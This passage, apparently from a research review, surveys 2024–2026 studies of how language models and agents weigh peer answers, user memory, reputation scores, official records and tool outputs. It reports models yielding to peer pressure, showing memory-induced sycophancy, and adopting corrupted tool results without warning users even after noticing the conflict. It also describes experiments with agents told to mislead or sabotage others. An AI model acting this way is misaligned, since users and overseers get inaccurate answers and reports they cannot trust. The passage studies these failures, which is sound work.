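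The results may conflict because the methods differ. Instructions that call a lab world-leading give an opinion of the source, which a model might take as a hint about how to score the paper. The second study instead varied who the authors were. Neither study tests this explanation, and the null result covers only two models, so it doesn't show that prestige never matters.

### Another agent's past answers

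You can learn more about a source from a few past answers than from a job title. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called KAIROS, in which a model takes a multiple-choice quiz with three to six other players. The prompt shows the questions from four earlier rounds with every player's answers, including the model's, followed by a new question and the other players' answers to it.

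The researchers wrote the other players' answers themselves. They first asked the model each question on its own, so they knew its original answer and how plausible it found the other options. In the new round, a player could do one of three things:

- repeat the model's original answer;
- choose the most plausible wrong answer other than the model's own;
- choose the least plausible wrong answer if the model had been right, or the correct answer if it had been wrong.

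They also varied the share of earlier rounds in which the players had agreed with the model, which they call the trust level. It doesn't measure how often the players were right. The table shows how Qwen2.5-14B, a model from 2024, responded to players who had never agreed with it and to players who always had.

| Players' answer in the new round | What the percentage measures | Never agreed before | Always agreed before |
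|---|---|---|---|
| Least plausible wrong answer | Originally correct answers that the model kept | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Most plausible wrong answer | Originally correct answers that the model kept | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| The model's own correct answer | Originally correct answers that the model kept | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Correct answer | Originally wrong answers that the model corrected | 67.1% | 72.5% |
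| The model's own wrong answer | Originally wrong answers that the model corrected | 9.2% | 2.9% |

The 51.2% is a share of the questions Qwen had answered correctly on its own, and the 72.5% is a share of those it had answered wrongly. Qwen had answered more questions correctly than wrongly, so a history of agreement did more harm to its accuracy than the two percentages suggest.

On its own, Qwen answered about 64% of the questions correctly. Suppose the players disagree with it on 100 questions, choosing an implausible answer when it is right and the correct answer when it is wrong. If the players had never agreed with it before, Qwen would keep 47 of its 64 correct answers and fix 24 of its 36 wrong ones, for a total of 71, which is better than answering alone. If they had always agreed with it, it would keep 33 and fix 26, for a total of 59, which is worse than answering alone.

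The evidence is also stronger for the loss of correct answers than for the gain in corrected ones. The test has 3,000 questions, so if the conditions were about equally common, each percentage is based on roughly 70 questions for corrected answers and roughly 130 for kept answers. Chance could easily explain the rise in corrected answers from 67.1% to 72.5%, but not the fall in kept answers from 73.6% to 51.2%.

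When players had never agreed with it, Qwen resisted implausible answers somewhat better than plausible ones, as a model that weighs the options should. This advantage disappeared when the players had always agreed with it. The gap is small enough that it may be noise, but it is what one would expect if the model gave less attention to the question when it trusted the players more.

Another player's past agreement with the model is some evidence that the player is accurate, if the model's own answers are usually right. Suppose each question has four options, the model is right 64% of the time, and everyone's mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. A player who is right 90% of the time will agree with the model on 59% of questions, and one who is right half the time will agree on 38%. Four agreements in a row are about six times as likely with the better player.

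But four agreements are about eight times as probable from a player who copies the model, mistakes included, as from an accurate player. Perfect agreement is therefore better evidence that another agent thinks like the model than that it is accurate. This matters when all of a system's agents run on the same model, because they may well share its mistakes.

Song and colleagues asked for only the answer, with no written reasoning, so the models had little chance to work through a question before choosing. A model that reasons first might rely less on the other players. Research on a training method called Epistemic Context Learning also found that some models barely use a history like this.

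### A history with the user

A person who uses the same assistant for months also builds up a record. If most of their factual claims have been correct, that is evidence about the next one. Familiarity alone doesn't make a claim more likely to be true, so a hundred friendly conversations about recipes are not evidence for someone's claim about a drug interaction.

There is little evidence on whether familiarity makes assistants check less. Research on assistants with long-term memory mostly tests whether a particular stored belief affects later answers. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term *memory-induced sycophancy* for cases where a question needs a neutral, factual answer but the assistant's reply inappropriately follows beliefs or personal attributes in the user's stored history. *OP-Bench* (2026) also tests whether an assistant will confirm a memory it doesn't have, such as one of a conversation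 that never took place.

Memory makes ordinary sycophancy harder to detect because, as *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out, the user no longer has to repeat the belief. Someone who reads only the current conversation may see a neutral question and a biased answer, with nothing to explain the bias. The assistant has to classify each memory as evidence, background, personal preference, outdated or irrelevant. A user's preference for a software library may help with a recommendation, but it has no bearing on whether the library has a security flaw.

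*Recalling Too Well* (2026) shows that later sycophancy depends on the earlier conversation as well as the user's belief. In its simulated chats, a user stated something false and the assistant either supported or criticised it. The memory system Zep then stored the conversation. On moral questions, later answers were sycophantic 24.8% of the time if the assistant had been supportive and 15.7% if it had been critical. On science questions, the rates were 8.5% and 3.6%. When the user also admitted the mistake, sycophancy fell sharply in all the memory systems tested.

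An assistant that challenges a false claim today may therefore give better answers weeks later. But these results concern what the memory contains. An assistant could produce all of them even if it treated new and old users exactly alike, as long as the same false belief was in its memory.

To test the effect of familiarity, an experimenter could give an assistant three histories of equal length: one in which the user's factual claims were mostly right, one in which they were mostly wrong, and one with only small talk. The user would then make a new claim, true or false, that the assistant could check. If the assistant accepted more false claims after small talk than with no history, familiarity would be replacing the check. If only the accurate history had this effect, the assistant would be using the user's track record, though it might still be giving that record too much weight.

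### How reputation systems compute trust

Systems with many agents often turn each agent's history into a number. One common method is the *beta reputation system*, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002. If a source has had r good outcomes and s bad ones, then

trust = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The added 1 and 2 come from assuming at the start that every level of reliability is equally likely. A newcomer therefore scores 0.5, and the score approaches the observed success rate as outcomes accumulate.

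The beta score is a best estimate, so it can be high after only a few outcomes. A more cautious method is the *Wilson lower bound*, the bottom of a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate:

lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of good outcomes, n is the number of outcomes, and z is 1.96. The trusted contributor had 190 sound patches out of 200, so p is 0.95 and n is 200. The numerator is 0.928 and the denominator is 1.019, so the bound is 0.91.

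| Record | Success rate | Beta score | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 190 of 200 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 6 of 8 (payment code only) | 75% | 0.70 | 0.41 |

The first row matches the length of the histories in KAIROS, which is four rounds. Even if the other players had been right in all four, the cautious score would be only 0.51.

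*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a program for several agents that write to a shared memory. When two entries conflict, the program decides which to keep without consulting a language model, and it uses the Wilson bound for high-stakes decisions. An agent's trust score changes only when an outside source has established who was right, so an agent can't raise its score by expressing confidence or repeating itself.

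Their program also moves trust scores back towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days, so a score of 0.91 falls to 0.71 after a month without activity and 0.60 after two. Each agent has a separate score for each field, so an agent with an excellent record in coding starts at 0.5 in medicine. In the patch example, a separate score for payment code would replace the contributor's 0.91 with 0.41.

### How a score enters the decision

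A trust score can be accurate and still have too much influence. When two entries conflict, Jlassi and colleagues' program by default scores each one with the plain average of three numbers between 0 and 1: how recent the entry is, how good its evidence is and how much the program trusts the agent. For evidence, an unsupported claim gets 0.30, a document 0.75, a tool's output up to 0.85 and a database record up to 0.90. If the averages differ by less than 0.05, the program keeps both entries and continues to use the older one.

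Suppose an agent with a trust score of 0.95 has written, without evidence, that a patch passed its tests. A new agent, with a trust score of 0.5, then submits output from a test run in which the patch failed. If the two entries score the same on recency, the new agent's entry scores 0.55 higher on evidence and 0.45 lower on trust. Its average is only 0.03 higher, so the program leaves the conflict unresolved and the unsupported claim stays in use.

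Under Bayes' rule, a sufficiently accurate test would outweigh almost any record, but in an average, a good record can add the same amount however strong the opposing evidence is. Different weights would change this example, but any fixed weights limit how much a check can count.

Track records can still improve such a system. On an artificial set of conflicts, the full program decided 58% of cases and chose a wrong entry over a right one in 12.7% of those. When the researchers gave every agent a neutral trust score, the error rate rose to 15.5% and the program decided only 33% of cases. The test favored track records, because the trust scores came from the same sources' earlier answers to the same questions.

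Reputation made a much larger difference in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each agent in the system checks the messages it receives for problems such as factual errors and misuse of tools. It keeps a beta score for every other agent and stops sending work to those with bad records. The researchers then added agents told to mislead the rest, and measured accuracy on a standard set of exam questions.

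| Honest and misleading agents | Accuracy without reputation | Accuracy with reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| 4 and 1 | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| 3 and 2 | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| 2 and 3 | 33.3% | 83.0% |

The reputation scores here come from inspecting each message as it arrives, so they don't replace checking. The test also favoured relying on reputation, because the misleading agents had instructions to mislead from the start, which made their past behaviour an excellent guide to what they would do next.

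Trust scores can change what language models reason about when the models decide for themselves how to use the scores. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated a series of deals while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. Each agent had a minimum it should accept and a private table of points for calculating exactly what an offer was worth to it. After each negotiation, the agents updated their trust in one another.

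Without trust scores, agents considered the proposer's credibility in about 2% of their votes. With trust scores, Grok-4.1-Fast considered it in more than 90% of votes and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 20% to 63%. When an offer met an agent's minimum, the agent was 9 to 40 percentage points more likely to accept it from a trusted proposer than from a distrusted one, depending on the condition.

But trust never led an agent to accept an offer below its minimum. Agents could check this easily and conclusively by adding up the points. The result suggests that a record is less dangerous when the check is easy and gives a clear answer, although a reviewer looking for a hidden fault has a harder job than a negotiator adding up its own points. Rejecting an adequate offer from a distrusted proposer isn't necessarily a mistake either, since a better offer may follow.

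### What a reputation score leaves out

These formulas count outcomes and ignore how hard each task was. Suppose agents A and B both succeed on 99% of easy tasks, but A succeeds on 60% of hard ones and B on 70%. If A takes on 190 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, while B takes on 100 of each, A will have a success rate of about 97% and B 84.5%. Anyone who chooses by score will give the next hard task to A, even though B is better at hard tasks.

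This can happen without any attempt to cheat, for example if a manager gives new agents easy work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each covering a particular skill. A delegator who needs a legal translation could then look for an agent with a credential in that skill.

Scoring each field separately makes the record more relevant but leaves less evidence for each score. For a source that has never failed, the Wilson bound simplifies to n / (n + 3.84), so it takes 35 successes in a row to reach 0.9. A system with fifty fields would need 1,750 successes to give one agent that score in all of them. Starting from 0.5 in every new field also discards useful information, because an agent that writes good Python probably writes better JavaScript than an unknown agent does. The designer still faces the reference-class problem of deciding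 where one field ends and the next begins.

A source's reliability can also change. Suppose the trusted contributor starts using a new tool, and half of their next 20 patches are faulty. Their full record is now 200 sound patches out of 220, so their beta score has fallen only from 0.95 to 0.91. The decay that Jlassi and colleagues use would not help much, because it depends on elapsed time and the contributor is still submitting patches.

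Sarker and colleagues multiply the weight of old evidence by 0.9 after every negotiation. Applied to every patch, this method would give the contributor a score of about 0.88 before the change and 0.55 after the 20 patches, half of which were faulty. The score responds faster, but the method never holds more than about ten patches' worth of evidence. A contributor with a perfect record could therefore score no higher than 0.92, and a single faulty patch would then reduce the score to 0.83.

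AI agents can change more abruptly than people. A company can replace the model behind an agent overnight and keep the name, so that the agent's track record describes the old model. No steady rate of forgetting past outcomes handles this well, because the old evidence should lose most of its value at once. A system that recorded which model version produced each outcome could start a new score, but only if the replacement was reported or detected.

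Tomašev and colleagues propose that the system check trusted sources less, which would also make a change in a source's reliability hard to detect. The agents with the best scores would have the fewest new outcomes checked, so their scores would be the slowest to reflect a decline.

Reports from other agents can supply some of the missing information, but defences against false reports may also block true ones. In Li and colleagues' system, an agent compares each report about another agent with its own opinion. If the two differ too much, it counts the report against the witness and ignores it unless it already trusts that witness. This stops a dishonest agent from ruining a good reputation. But when a reliable agent starts to fail, the first witness to notice will also disagree with everyone else, and may lose credibility for an accurate report.

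## Records and tool reports accepted in place of a check

A reputation score describes a source, but many systems also give a judge a report on the case itself, such as a register entry for a document or a program's analysis of some code. Such a report is usually better evidence than a reputation, but it can be wrong or incomplete. In several recent experiments, models often followed the report without checking it, even though they could have compared it with other material in the prompt or with their own working.

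### A register with missing entries

An answer can quote a document accurately and still be wrong because a newer document has replaced it. In November 2026, Shah and colleagues tested whether LLM judges catch this error, using the internet's technical standards, known as RFCs, because their publisher keeps an exact index of replacements. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote a faulty answer that cited the old RFC after the new one had replaced it. The judge saw the question, the answer, and the title, date and abstract of both documents. The researchers cut any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement, so the judge had to infer it.

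One question is which document specifies "Mobile Networks Considerations for IPv6 Deployment" as of 1 October 2026. The answer cites RFC 6312, from July 2011. The prompt also contains RFC 6342, from August 2011, which has the same title and abstract. A judge that compares the two has good evidence that the later one replaced the earlier. It should flag the answer, name RFC 6312 and give "superseded" as the reason.

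In some versions, the prompt also includes a line from an amendment record, a list of which documents have replaced which. For this item, the line wrongly lists RFC 6312 as in force because the researchers had deleted the entry showing that it had been replaced. They deleted 24 of the 48 such entries at random, and the table shows how many of the 24 resulting faults each judge caught.

| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record | Misses with no finding at all |
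|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 23 of 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 13 of 15 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 24 of 24 |

Every fault that a judge caught with the record, it also caught without it. Shah and colleagues then repeated the test with another random set of 24 deletions, half of them new, and every judge again caught fewer faults when given the record. Across the 36 different deletions in the two sets, the share caught fell by 81 percentage points for Gemini, 61 for GPT-5.5 and Gemma, and 31 for Claude. The ranking of the judges is less certain than the drop. In an earlier pilot with different deletions, Claude caught 11 faults from the texts alone and still caught 10 of them with the record.

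With the incomplete record, which still listed 24 of the 48 faults, Gemini caught 25 faults and Gemma caught 23, about the same as the 24 that a plain lookup would catch. From the texts alone, Gemini had caught 43 and Gemma 31.

A complete record, on the other hand, helped all four judges. Each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults and raised fewer false alarms on answers that cited an RFC which a newer one had amended but not replaced. With only the texts, each judge wrongly flagged between 6 and 9 of 48 such answers, always where the two titles were nearly identical. With the complete record, Claude wrongly flagged four and the others none.

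Whether a judge should follow the record therefore depends on how complete it is. From the texts alone, Gemini flagged 43 of the 48 replaced documents and 6 of the 48 amended ones, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of about 7. If a record lists half of all replacements, an "in force" line is half as probable for a replaced document as for a current one, and it halves the odds of a replacement. Starting from even odds, the document has still probably been replaced (78%), and the judge should flag it. If the record lists 95% of replacements, the same line divides the odds by 20, the probability falls to 26%, and the judge should let the answer pass. (This assumes that the record's gaps have nothing to do with how alike the documents look.)

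In the main version of the test, the judges were not told in the prompt that anything was missing, so trusting the record was defensible. But a careful reviewer would at least have mentioned that the texts supported the opposite conclusion.

### Why most misses came without comment

Some conflicts may have gone unreported because the reply format's list of permitted reasons had no entry for a record that conflicts with the texts. Shah and colleagues later added one. Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults, so it had probably been detecting many conflicts that it had no obvious way to report. GPT-5.5 used it on only two and Gemma on three, so the format explains little of their failure to report conflicts. Claude never used it, although its ordinary catches rose from 9 to 13.

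The models also missed many of the faults when the line was true. When it read "no replacement recorded", Gemini caught 6 of the 24 faults, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Claude caught 11 and Gemma caught none. All four still caught far fewer than they had from the texts.

The judges may have trusted the record because the prompt presented it as an official lookup. They may also have given a short, explicit line more weight than an inference from two abstracts, or read the line as part of the question rather than as evidence. When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma recovered most of the catches it had lost. The line was still as short and explicit as before, so this favours trust as the explanation for the other three judges.

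### False assurances and false alarms

An "in force" line is reassuring because it implies that there is nothing to object to. In October 2026, Liu and Gao tested whether models treat reassuring reports differently from alarming ones. They took C and C++ functions with a known vulnerability, along with the repaired version of each. They wrote a program to produce notes on every risky operation in a function, listing the checks that protected it and the protections it lacked.

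The researchers then falsified some of the notes. They wrote a *false assurance* that the missing check was present in a vulnerable function, or a *false alarm* that the added check was absent from a repaired one. A model could refute either note by reading the function. In one example, the code did not check that a number was non-negative, and the false note placed this check on line 12, which contained only a return statement.

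They measured how much further each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim than true notes about the same operations did:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The assurance shift uses vulnerable functions and the alarm shift uses repaired ones. Liu and Gao developed the measure on four model configurations, then fixed their hypothesis and tested seven new models. For the new models, the mean assurance shift was +0.11 and the mean alarm shift was −0.06. The mean asymmetry was +0.16, with a 95% interval from +0.10 to +0.24.

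The negative alarm shift means that telling a model that a check was missing made it slightly less likely to call the function vulnerable. A model that became 8 points more likely to answer "safe" after any false note, whatever its content, would also have an asymmetry of +0.16, so the number alone doesn't show that models accept assurances but check alarms.

The models' written answers are better evidence for that. Deepseek-chat, one of the original four configurations, disputed the note in 80% of its answers after a false alarm but only 28% after a false assurance. After an alarm, models typically went to the operation, found the check and called the note a false positive. After an assurance, they more often repeated it as fact and moved on to other parts of the code. Liu and Gao conclude that models search for a check when told it is missing but stop searching when told it is present.

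False assurances might be harder to refute, because the model has to establish that no check exists, whereas it can refute a false alarm by finding one. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim in a separate call. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually do the verification that it had skipped during the audit. But it also rejected 45% of the *true* warnings, which suggests that some of its success against false alarms came from a general tendency to reject warnings. And when a function had several false claims, the model was less likely to refute all of them if they were assurances. Difficulty probably explains some of the gap, but not most of it.

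False assurances lowered the share of vulnerable functions that deepseek-chat detected from 75% with true notes to 64%. Four of the seven new models lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the eleven configurations, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%.

False assurances did not mislead three of the models in the main set of functions: qwen-plus, deepseek-flash with reasoning, and kimi-k2.6. All three called most functions vulnerable whatever the notes contained. With true notes, kimi-k2.6 cleared only 22% of the repaired functions, so its resistance to false assurances is weak evidence that it checked the code. Qwen-plus showed the strongest evidence of checking, disputing 45% of false assurances and 36% of false alarms. On a fresh set of functions, however, false assurances lowered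 its detection rate by 11 points.

### Corrupted tool returns

When an agent searches the web or runs a calculation, the tool is often the check, and the agent is normally right to believe the result. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested what happens when the result is wrong. They gave 14 models three tools and altered what the tools returned:

- In web search results, they replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one.
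- In document summaries from another language model, they replaced one main claim with a false one.
- In the output of a code executor, they multiplied or divided each number by a factor of up to two, and reversed its sign in half of the problems.

The researchers also asked each question three times without the tool, and counted the model as able to answer alone if it was right at least twice.

| Tool | Altered content used in the final answer | The same, for items the model could answer alone |
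|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Most of the 14 were small or mid-sized models, but stronger ones had the same problem. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 used the altered answer between 49% and 59% of the time. For questions they had answered correctly without searching, the range was 33% to 40%.

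Some of these changes were reasonable. A model that correctly names an office-holder from memory should still give more weight to a current search, because the office may have changed hands since its training. Changing an answer that can't go out of date is harder to defend. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey that never reached orbit, when the search results named him.

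Real calculators almost never make mistakes, so a model whose own answer differs slightly from a calculator's should normally defer to it. In one version of a test, researchers changed the calculator's output by more than a factor of two, and sometimes by a factor of a hundred. Models still used the altered output on 22.7% of the problems they could solve alone, although a rough estimate would have exposed many of these errors. In another version with smaller changes, GPT-5.4-nano gave up 60% of the answers it could work out alone, compared with 7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 5% for Muse-Glimmer-30B.

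Models sometimes noticed the problem and still reported the wrong number. When two Qwen3 reasoning models adopted altered code output, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of cases, and the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across all the models, only 4.2% of final answers that used altered search results or code output included a warning to the user. As with Gemini in the document test, a model may have noticed a conflict even if its answer doesn't mention one.

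On arithmetic, six models used altered code output 40.2% of the time when it came from a tool they had called, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output. The models may have worked out the sum themselves when they had no tool to call. For web search, the rates were about the same, at 75.4% and 77.4%.

*ToolGate* (2026) found a lower rate of harm in agents that answer questions about images. It recorded the agent's best answer before and after each tool call. When the earlier answer was right and the tool's output was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases, or 13.9%. The figure is rough, because two rounds of automatic labelling disagreed on 35% of the cases. The agents could still see the image, which may have helped them keep their answers.

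Misleading evidence can be worse than none. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this on models from 2024, using questions that required facts from several pages. They scored answers by how many words they shared with the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 when its searches returned the right pages, 22.3 when they returned no evidence and 4.7 when they returned misleading pages. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same three conditions. When only the early results were misleading and later searches returned the right pages, Qwen scored 39.1, so most of the damage came from searches that kept returning misleading pages.

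Near-total agreement with a tool can also be reasonable. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) had agents built on Qwen2.5 models, also from 2024, sort academic papers by subject with the help of a trained classifier. The 7-billion-parameter model agreed with the classifier between 97.6% and 99.2% of the time, depending on the type of paper. The 1.5-billion-parameter model agreed only about 60% of the time.

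Wang and Vemuri describe this as deference that increases as models improve. But the smaller model lost accuracy when it disagreed with the classifier. The larger one usually had good reason to defer, since without the tool it was right on only 16% to 42% of papers, compared with 30% to 71% for the classifier. Its failure to look for signs of error is harder to justify. The classifier also offered a score that indicated when its label was likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases the agent made only one of its six available calls.

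### Senior agents and their subordinates

In larger systems, the report often comes from another agent, and a senior agent turns several reports into a decision. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as the senior agent, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They wrote the subordinates' material in advance so they could change one part and keep the rest the same.

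In the first task, the senior agent ruled on real US Supreme Court cases. The researchers changed one side's argument so that it misstated a procedural fact, such as how the lower court had ruled, and left the case record correct. The error carried over into only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. The agent may have checked the record, or it may have remembered the cases from training. With the ordinary prompt, the agent openly corrected the error in only 9% of rulings.

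This result is compatible with the document test, because in both experiments models mostly sided with the source that the prompt presented as the official record. That record was correct in the court cases but wrong in the document test, where judges missed many errors that the texts exposed.

Agents did worse when they had to judge the quality of the reports. In a simulated conference, they read a research paper and four reviews, then decided whether to accept the paper. Three reviews were generic and argued against the conference's actual decision, while one supported that decision with specific points from the paper. Claude Opus 5 followed the generic majority on 20% of papers and GLM-5.3 did so on 71%, with an average of 48% across agents.

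These percentages overstate the influence of the reviews, because agents that saw only the paper disagreed with the conference 31% of the time. The reviews therefore account for about 17 of the 48 points. The difference was zero for Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. Agents gave some weight to quality, favouring the specific side when two reviews were specific and the two opposing ones were generic. But on a smaller set of papers, they followed a generic majority 28% of the time when it was two to one, 53% at three to one and 62% at four to one. Some of that increase is reasonable, because three independent opinions are better evidence than two, but templated reviews give little reason to believe that anyone examined the paper.

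A second level of approval added very little. One agent wrote a recommendation, and another read it along with the same paper and reviews and made the final decision. With the ordinary prompt, the two agreed in 933 of 944 cases.

In the last task, the senior agent wrote a report for a UK parliamentary inquiry. Two witnesses each made a claim with two stated limitations, such as a small sample or a restricted period. Depending on the model, the reports left out both limitations for between 20% and 65% of the claims they cited. The exact rates are doubtful, because three human annotators who read a sample of the reports gave estimates of the overall share ranging from 14% to 85%.

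These agents read their material and, in a typical run, opened every file they had, so a log of opened files isn't enough to confirm that they checked anything.

### Judges that ignore the reference answer

Models do not always follow the information in a prompt. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 model judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. A judge that followed its instructions would do just as well as before, because the task was only to compare the candidate with the reference.

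Many judges did much worse. On science questions with a randomly chosen wrong reference, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Judges often rejected candidate answers that matched the reference perfectly, because both were wrong. When the wrong reference was plausible, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 22 points instead of 49. When the new reference agreed with what the judge already believed, the drop almost disappeared. The judges were evidently relying on their own knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference, as they had been asked to do.

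In the search experiment, too, the models Yang and colleagues tested used a plausible wrong answer far more often (68.0% of the time) than an unrelated one, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor (12.6%). Models seem to resist supplied material most when it clearly contradicts something they know. A judge that knows the answer to a science question has grounds to reject a wrong reference, but a judge that never learned which RFC replaced another has to work that out from the texts.

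Newer models and reasoning models were much better at following the reference. GPT-5's accuracy on the same science questions fell by only 2.3 points, while Qwen3-30B's fell by 49.3 points without reasoning and 13.8 with it. But a judge that treated everything in its prompt as true would also do well on this test, and it would catch none of the 24 faults missing from the amendment record.

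## Resemblance to a known case or to the model's own output

A judge with no track record to consult can still compare the case with others it has seen. Similar cases tend to have similar answers, so if a patch closely resembles one that passed every test last week, it is probably sound too.

A patch can closely resemble an earlier one and still need a different verdict, because the verdict may depend on a single line. Suppose last week's patch checked the length of a user's name before copying it into memory, and today's patch is identical in 39 of its 40 lines but leaves out the check. The two patches should get opposite verdicts. The value of a resemblance depends on how often cases this similar have the same answer, and the resemblance alone can't show whether the present case is an exception.

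Kahneman and Tversky's representativeness heuristic is the habit of judging probability by resemblance. *CBEVAL* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024) found that most leading models of the time answered that a man with a gift for mental arithmetic was more likely to have won the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, than to be a police officer.

### Documents with nearly the same title

In the document test, judges without an amendment record had to infer from titles, dates and abstracts whether a newer RFC had replaced the one cited. Shah and colleagues paired each of the 48 replacements with a decoy, an older RFC that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The old and new titles were nearly identical in 33 of the replacements, and the researchers chose the decoys so that this was also true of 33 decoys. A judge that flagged every pair with nearly identical titles would catch 33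 replacements and wrongly flag 33 updates, so its flags would not distinguish replacements from updates.

| Judge | Similar titles: replacements caught | Similar titles: updates wrongly flagged | Different titles: replacements caught | Different titles: updates wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33 of 33 | 8 of 33 | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 of 33 | 6 of 33 | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
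| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 of 33 | 9 of 33 | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 29 of 33 | 6 of 33 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

All four judges did much better than comparing titles alone would. Among pairs with similar titles, a flag from GPT-5.5 has a likelihood ratio of about 4. But every update the judges wrongly flagged had nearly the same title as the newer document, and they missed more replacements when the title had changed.

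The judges may also have relied on how similar the abstracts were, which the researchers had not matched between replacements and decoys. When the titles were similar, the old and new abstracts typically had a similarity of 0.80 for replacements and 0.17 for decoys, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a replacement had a different title, Claude caught 5 of the 6 with overlapping abstracts and 2 of the 9 without. These groups are tiny, and the researchers chose the cutoff for overlap after seeing the data.

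Shah and colleagues hesitate to call this a shortcut. An RFC that repeats an older one's title and abstract has often replaced it, so resemblance can be good evidence in this collection. Some of the false alarms are also defensible. All four judges flagged a document whose newer neighbour defines a new version of the same protocol, and a person asking which document specifies the protocol might want the new version. The larger worry is that a judge could do well on RFCs and badly on other documents. The judges were weakest on pairs that looked different, and a contract amendment may look nothing like the contract it changes.

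Another control used the same documents but changed the date in the question to one before the replacement existed, so the cited document was correct. In a pilot, Qwen2.5-32B caught 42 of the 48 replaced documents, about as many as the frontier judges. It also flagged 43 of the 48 answers that were correct on their date, so it was flagging old documents without comparing dates. The four judges in the table wrongly flagged at most three.

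### Familiar problems with a changed detail

Famous puzzles are a harder test of whether a model relies on resemblance, because it may have memorised their answers. If researchers change the detail that the answer depends on, a model that repeats the old answer will be wrong.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, did this with 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is the next day. Nine models answered every riddle ten times without extended reasoning, and 100 people answered six riddles each.

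To measure memorisation, the researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked for the rest word for word. The table includes four of the nine models.

| | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Originals recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 30% |
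| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% | 10% |
| All nine models | 85% | 51% | |
| People | 51% | 81% | |

When models got an altered riddle wrong, 91% of their mistakes came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. But Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still answered most of the altered ones correctly.

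Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models fail to examine whether the particular question needs a trick. They accept that looking for one may be statistically rational, and one could argue that it is a sensible guess about what the user wants, since a question in the form of a riddle invites a clever answer. But people who read the same words mostly answered literally, which supports the criticism of the models. A few of the intended answers are debatable, such as 25 December for the end of Christmas, but the scoring accepted some alternatives that made logical sense.

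In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles to make them trivial. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

The chameleons can't all end up the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons ended up maroon, there would be no purple or yellow ones, and the difference between those two counts would be 0, so it must have started as a multiple of 3. The same reasoning applies to the other colours, but the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these is divisible by 3.

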